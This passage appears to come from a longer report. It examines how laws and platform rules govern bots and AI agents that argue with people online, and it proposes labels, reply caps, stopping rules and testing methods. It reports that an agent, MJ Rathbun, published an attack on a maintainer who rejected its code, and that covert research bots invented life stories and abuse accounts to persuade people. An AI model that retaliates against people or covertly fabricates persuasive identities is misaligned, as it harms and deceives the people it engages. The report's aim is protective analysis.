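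According to the law firm William Fry, the guidelines on the EU's AI Act list bots on social networks among the systems that must disclose that they are AI. Another firm, Stephenson Harwood, points out that the guidelines exclude automation that isn't AI, such as rule-based quick answers. A bot that follows a fixed script therefore probably doesn't have to disclose itself, even though such bots have kept people arguing for hours. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

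California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or a vote. According to Mondaq, the law gives injured people no right of their own to sue. Suppose Marta, the invented shopkeeper, lives in California. If her town is about to vote on closing the street, a covert bot that lies to her to win votes breaks the law, but the same lies would probably be legal if the council had already decided.

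Attempts to go further have had mixed results. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have widened the bot law, but a committee shelved it in August 2025. The newer California AI Transparency Act, which Ungovr lists as starting on 2 August 2026, covers images, video and audio, so it does little for arguments in text. In July 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require chatbot companies to give users clear disclosures, based on a template that EPIC (2026) helped write.

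The platforms' own rules are stricter. X requires an automated account's profile to carry a label, name the operator and link to a human-managed account. It also forbids bots from posing as people. Reddit began showing an "[App]" label on the profiles of automated accounts on 31 March 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Reddit also requires bots and AI agents to identify themselves and register.

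The table applies the present rules to four earlier cases.

| Bot | EU duty to disclose | California's bot law | Present rules of X or Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| @AI_AGW | Probably exempt as a script | Probably exempt, with no sale or vote | X forbids its uninvited replies |
| @arguetron | Probably exempt as a script | Probably exempt, with no sale or vote | X forbids it without a label and a named operator |
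| Zurich accounts | Unclear, since the Act exempts some research | Probably exempt, with no sale or vote | Reddit would probably treat them as unregistered apps |
| MJ Rathbun | Met, since it disclosed itself | Met, since it disclosed itself | X would require a named operator and prior approval |

Neither law would clearly have prevented any of these cases.

### What a label changes

The best argument for labeling bots, which doesn't depend on experimental results, is that a label lets people decide for themselves whether to argue with a machine. Users of r/changemyview were angry that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part in the experiment there.

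Telling people that an account is a bot may also make arguments less angry. People reported less anger at unfair offers from a computer than from a person, and Tadić's participants didn't retaliate against a confrontational bot. This is reasonable evidence that people take machines less personally, but all of it comes from laboratories. Nobody has randomly labelled bots in public threads and measured how angry people became.

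Labeling a bot as AI has a drawback, which is that people may argue back less. Tomaino and Jung found that arguing back less made people easier to persuade, and someone who doesn't object may also miss a bot's mistakes. In the British experiments, a bot told to rely on facts got 38% of its claims wrong. But Ballot and colleagues found that the AI label made a chatbot less persuasive, if anything, and Gallegos and colleagues found that it had no clear effect on single messages. Because these results are mixed, the risk is a poor reason to hide that an agent is a bot.

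A label that identifies who runs the bot might reduce the risk. Marta would learn less from "bot" than from "bot run by the developer who wants the street closed". A warning that ChatGPT was biased reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, so naming an operator with a stake in the argument could make readers more critical. X requires the operator's name only in the bot's profile, which someone replying from the thread may never open. Reddit's label appears beside the username in the discussion, according to Social Media Today, but it identifies only the software.

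Labels don't stop operators who ignore them, and on X the operator has to switch the label on. In July 2026, X removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to automate replies, Search Engine Journal reports, and it had removed about 1.7 million spam bots over roughly a year. Yet Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, conceded that it is hard to tell bots from real users at scale with tools and algorithms alone, according to Digital Today.

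Labels could even help covert bots if readers start to assume that every unlabeled account is human. Most participants in the study by Gallegos and colleagues didn't assume this, but they weren't used to a platform where all bots except covert ones have labels.

### Limits on uninvited replies

X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, forbid bots from finding posts by keyword and replying uninvited. A bot may reply only to people who have shown that they want an answer, for example by replying to the bot's own post, and it must give them an easy way to opt out. AI reply bots also need X's written approval before they start. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that in February 2026 X began blocking most automated replies through its programming interface unless the post's author has mentioned or quoted the replying account. Enterprise customers are exempt from this restriction.

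The rules allow one automated reply per interaction, which limits a bot's ability to send unprompted messages more than it limits the length of an argument. A labelled version of @arguetron could still argue for ten hours, because each message from its opponent would start a new interaction and allow another reply.

A cap on the whole exchange would work better against such long arguments. In the earlier invented model, a stubborn person with a 1% chance of giving up at each turn exchanged 198 messages with a bot on average. If the bot may reply only five times, the average falls to about 11, including a final message that the bot doesn't answer. For an ordinary person with a 10% chance of giving up, the average falls from 18 to about 8. The cap therefore shortens exchanges most for the people most likely to get stuck. It should reduce persuasion only modestly, since single messages sometimes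 persuaded people as well as a six-turn debate did, though conversations were more persuasive in the British experiments.

A serious objection to banning uninvited replies is that the ban would also exclude bots that might calm people down. If the appeals that Gennaro and colleagues tested worked as well at scale, a million of them would lead to about 36,000 extra deletions of xenophobic tweets, and a language model could write that many appeals cheaply.

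But those replies came from people using false names, and the chatbot that Foote and colleagues offered openly had no clear effect. The benefit of a labelled calming bot is therefore unproven. Moderators could still let one speak first on their own forum, where users have some say over the rules, and compare threads with and without it.

X's block began on a single date, so researchers could also compare threads that used to attract many automated replies with threads that attracted few, before and after the change. They would need to account for X's other anti-spam measures in the same months. No one seems to have published such a comparison yet.

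### A rule to stop when someone gets angry

A bot could also stop as soon as the other person becomes hostile, but it would have to recognise hostility. The usual software would mistake the insult that Marta only quoted for hostility and miss her sarcasm.

Errors by a hostility classifier matter less when a flag only stops the bot from replying than in most other uses. Suppose people send a bot 1,000 messages, 50 of them hostile, and the classifier catches 80% of the hostile messages but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 40 hostile messages and about 48 harmless ones. This would be unacceptable if each flag led to a ban, but here it only means that about 48 harmless messages go unanswered, so an operator can set the threshold low.

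X's developer guidelines contain a simpler version. They require a bot to stop when the user tells it to, and suggest that it look for common phrases. Searching for "stop" would also end the conversation when Marta writes "Stop pretending those shops were failing", and would miss "give it a rest", but a language model should handle both.

The rule needs an exception for bots that moderators use to calm other people's quarrels, since these bots reply because someone is hostile. Even these bots should stop when the hostility turns on them. They can still be useful if they stop early, since some of Munger's bots reduced slurs with a single rebuke.

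No experiment described so far has tested a stopping rule. Researchers could easily test one with volunteers by having a bot continue, fall silent or announce that it is leaving. The announcement might work worst, since an angry person could take it as the bot having the last word.

### Invented identities and named people

X forbids bots from impersonating humans, even when it has approved their AI-written replies. The ethical case for extending this ban to invented experiences is strong, because readers can't check them.

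It is unclear how much a ban on fabrication would reduce the bots' persuasiveness. The programmer Simon Willison suggests in a blog post about the Zurich experiment (Willison, 2025) that the bots may have done well because they could fabricate stories while honest commenters had to stick to the truth. If so, a ban would remove part of their advantage. In the British experiments, though, instructions to make things up didn't increase persuasion. An operator who wants to argue with facts can probably obey the ban with little loss of persuasiveness.

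To test this, researchers could give consenting readers the same argument with an invented story that the bot tells as its own, with a real story that the bot attributes to its source, or with no story. Comparing the three would show how much of the effect comes from hearing about someone's real experience and how much comes from the bot pretending the experience was its own.

Requiring human approval before an agent publishes anything about a named person could prevent some personal attacks. The evidence for this is one well-documented case, in which the agent MJ Rathbun published an attack that apparently no one had read beforehand. A person who read the draft might have stopped it. But the Zurich researchers read every comment before it was posted and still approved false accounts of abuse, so approval helps only if the reviewer has a standard to apply and is willing to reject a draft.

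If an operator has to approve every comment an agent writes, and the agent writes 200 a day, checking them at a minute each takes more than three hours. The operator will probably start to approve drafts without reading them. A rule that required approval for only some comments would be easier to keep. The agent could thank someone or answer their question by itself, but it would need approval to criticise their character, publish research about them or discuss them outside the thread where they met.

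The EU's exception for reviewed text gives deployers some incentive to check what they publish. It makes sense for a newspaper, but in a quarrel it could leave readers with less information about a text that someone only glanced at. The exception does not permit covert bots, because providers must still ensure that people are told when they are interacting with an AI system.

### Who answers for an agent

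MJ Rathbun's operator chose the agent's personality and routine but, by their own account, never ordered the attack. The operator is still the most responsible for it, because they let the agent publish without review, discouraged it from asking questions, and were the only person who could easily switch it off. X similarly tells users that they are "ultimately responsible" for what applications do with their accounts.

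An operator could fairly defend the first few hours by saying that such attacks are rare and that nobody could have predicted this one, particularly since no one has measured how often a combative personality file leads to an attack. This is a poor defence for leaving the agent running and its article online for the next six days. It is also weaker for anyone who sets up a similar agent now, after so much publicity.

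Others can share responsibility. A software maker that lets agents publish claims about people by default raises the chance of an attack, and an operator who removes a safeguard bears more of the blame. A model company could train its models to refuse to write such articles, but refusing every complaint about a named person would also block customers with a real grievance.

The AI Act partly addresses this. According to the European Commission, people can be deployers without technical control of a system if they decide what it is for and how to use it. Someone who sets an agent's personality and schedule would seem to qualify. But the definition excludes personal, non-professional activity, which might include a hobbyist's "social experiment". It also excludes platforms that only carry what others have generated. Article 50 concerns disclosure, not compensation, so someone who wants damages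 has to rely on the ordinary law of defamation or negligence, and Shambaugh didn't think the article about him was libellous.

Before Marta can hold anyone responsible, she has to find them. On X, she could start with the operator's name in the profile and the linked human account. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* requires operators to register and create a developer profile. If the operator skipped these steps or lied, she would need a court or the police to obtain whatever the platform has on file, which may not include the operator's name. Between July and December 2025, Reddit disclosed information in response to 861 of 1,223 requests from governments and law enforcement (about 70%), not counting private lawsuits.

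Knowing the operator's name may not settle who was at fault if the operator has deleted the agent's logs, as MJ Rathbun's operator probably did. Hosting companies could keep an agent's instructions, its changes to its own personality file and any human approvals for a few months, and release them only to a court. Operators would reasonably object that these logs contain private messages. A duty to keep logs would also be hard to enforce against someone who runs free software on a home computer.

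### Checking for humans without ending anonymity

Platforms could catch more covert bots by making every user prove who they are. The people who need a pseudonym most, such as abuse survivors or employees who criticise their employer, would then have to trust the platform with their real names or leave. Some of them are also among those most likely to be hurt by bots with invented life stories.

Reddit makes a related objection to Australia's age-check law, which it has asked the country's High Court to review. It argues that the law forces adults and minors through intrusive and possibly insecure checks, and interferes with political discussion. Reddit has a commercial interest in keeping registration easy, but that doesn't change the risk of a leak.

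Reddit's own policy is to confirm that a person is behind an account without learning who they are. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, only accounts that behave suspiciously have to pass a check. For now, they do this with a passkey or Face ID on their own device. Reddit is also considering World ID, a scanning system from a company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also runs.

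The choice of check matters because the software that picks out suspicious accounts makes mistakes. In the earlier hypothetical example, where 1% of 10,000 accounts were bots, a classifier flagged 90 bots and 495 people. To catch those 90 bots, the platform would also have to check the 495 people. Unlocking their phones would take them a few seconds, but uploading a passport would end their anonymity.

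A light check is also easier to beat. It shows that a person was present when the account passed, but not that this person writes the posts, and Reddit still allows people to post AI-written text. The Zurich researchers could have passed the check for one of their accounts by picking up a phone. Passing would be harder for an unattended agent that runs hundreds of accounts, so the check mainly hinders large covert networks.

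### How to test an agent before people meet it

The Zurich team's argument for secrecy is stronger for studying persuasion than for studying anger, because a covert researcher can't ask people how they feel without revealing the experiment. Other methods have different limitations.

| Method | What it can measure | What it misses about anger |
|---|---|---|
| Covert field trial | What unsuspecting people write in a real dispute | What they feel, and why some leave |
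| Archived threads | How readers judge a new reply to an old post | Any reaction from the person who wrote the post |
| Consenting panel | Reported anger, private opinions and later behaviour | Whether people would stay without payment |
| Simulated platform with real users | Effects of labels, likes and an audience | Fear for a real reputation |
| Simulated users | Rare misconduct by an agent | Human anger |

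OpenAI's tests on archived r/changemyview discussions belong in the second row. They can show that a model argues well before anyone deploys it on a forum. Researchers could also ask readers whether each reply seems insulting. But Marta may get angry the third time a bot ignores her, and an archive doesn't contain the messages she would have written in between.

Researchers could study emotional escalation with a panel of volunteers who agree in advance that some of their discussion partners over the next two months may be bots, without learning which ones. The researchers could then vary the labels and tone, ask about anger the next day, and explain everything afterwards. The main drawback is that everyone would be watching for bots, which makes a panel less like Twitter in 2016, though perhaps more like social media now.

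Simulated users are the best way to look for another case like MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a maintainer after he rejected its code. If one agent in 10,000 would attack somebody after a refusal, researchers would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They can't ask that many volunteers to reject an agent's code, but a language model can play the maintainer. These simulations would show how the agent behaves, but they wouldn't measure how much an attack hurts a real person.

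After these steps, a forum could hold an open trial with its moderators' agreement. Users would know about it and could opt out, and the researchers would randomly choose which threads a labelled bot joins. Both platforms' rules could permit this if the operator gets approval, but a covert trial would break them. Reddit also forbids using its data to infer users' politics or other sensitive traits, so researchers couldn't repeat the Zurich team's profiling.

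Such a trial would have to be large. If 5% of threads turn hostile without the bot and 7% with it, researchers would need about 2,200 threads in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The Zurich accounts posted only 1,783 comments in four months. Researchers should also count the users who stop posting, whom Bilewicz and colleagues left out.
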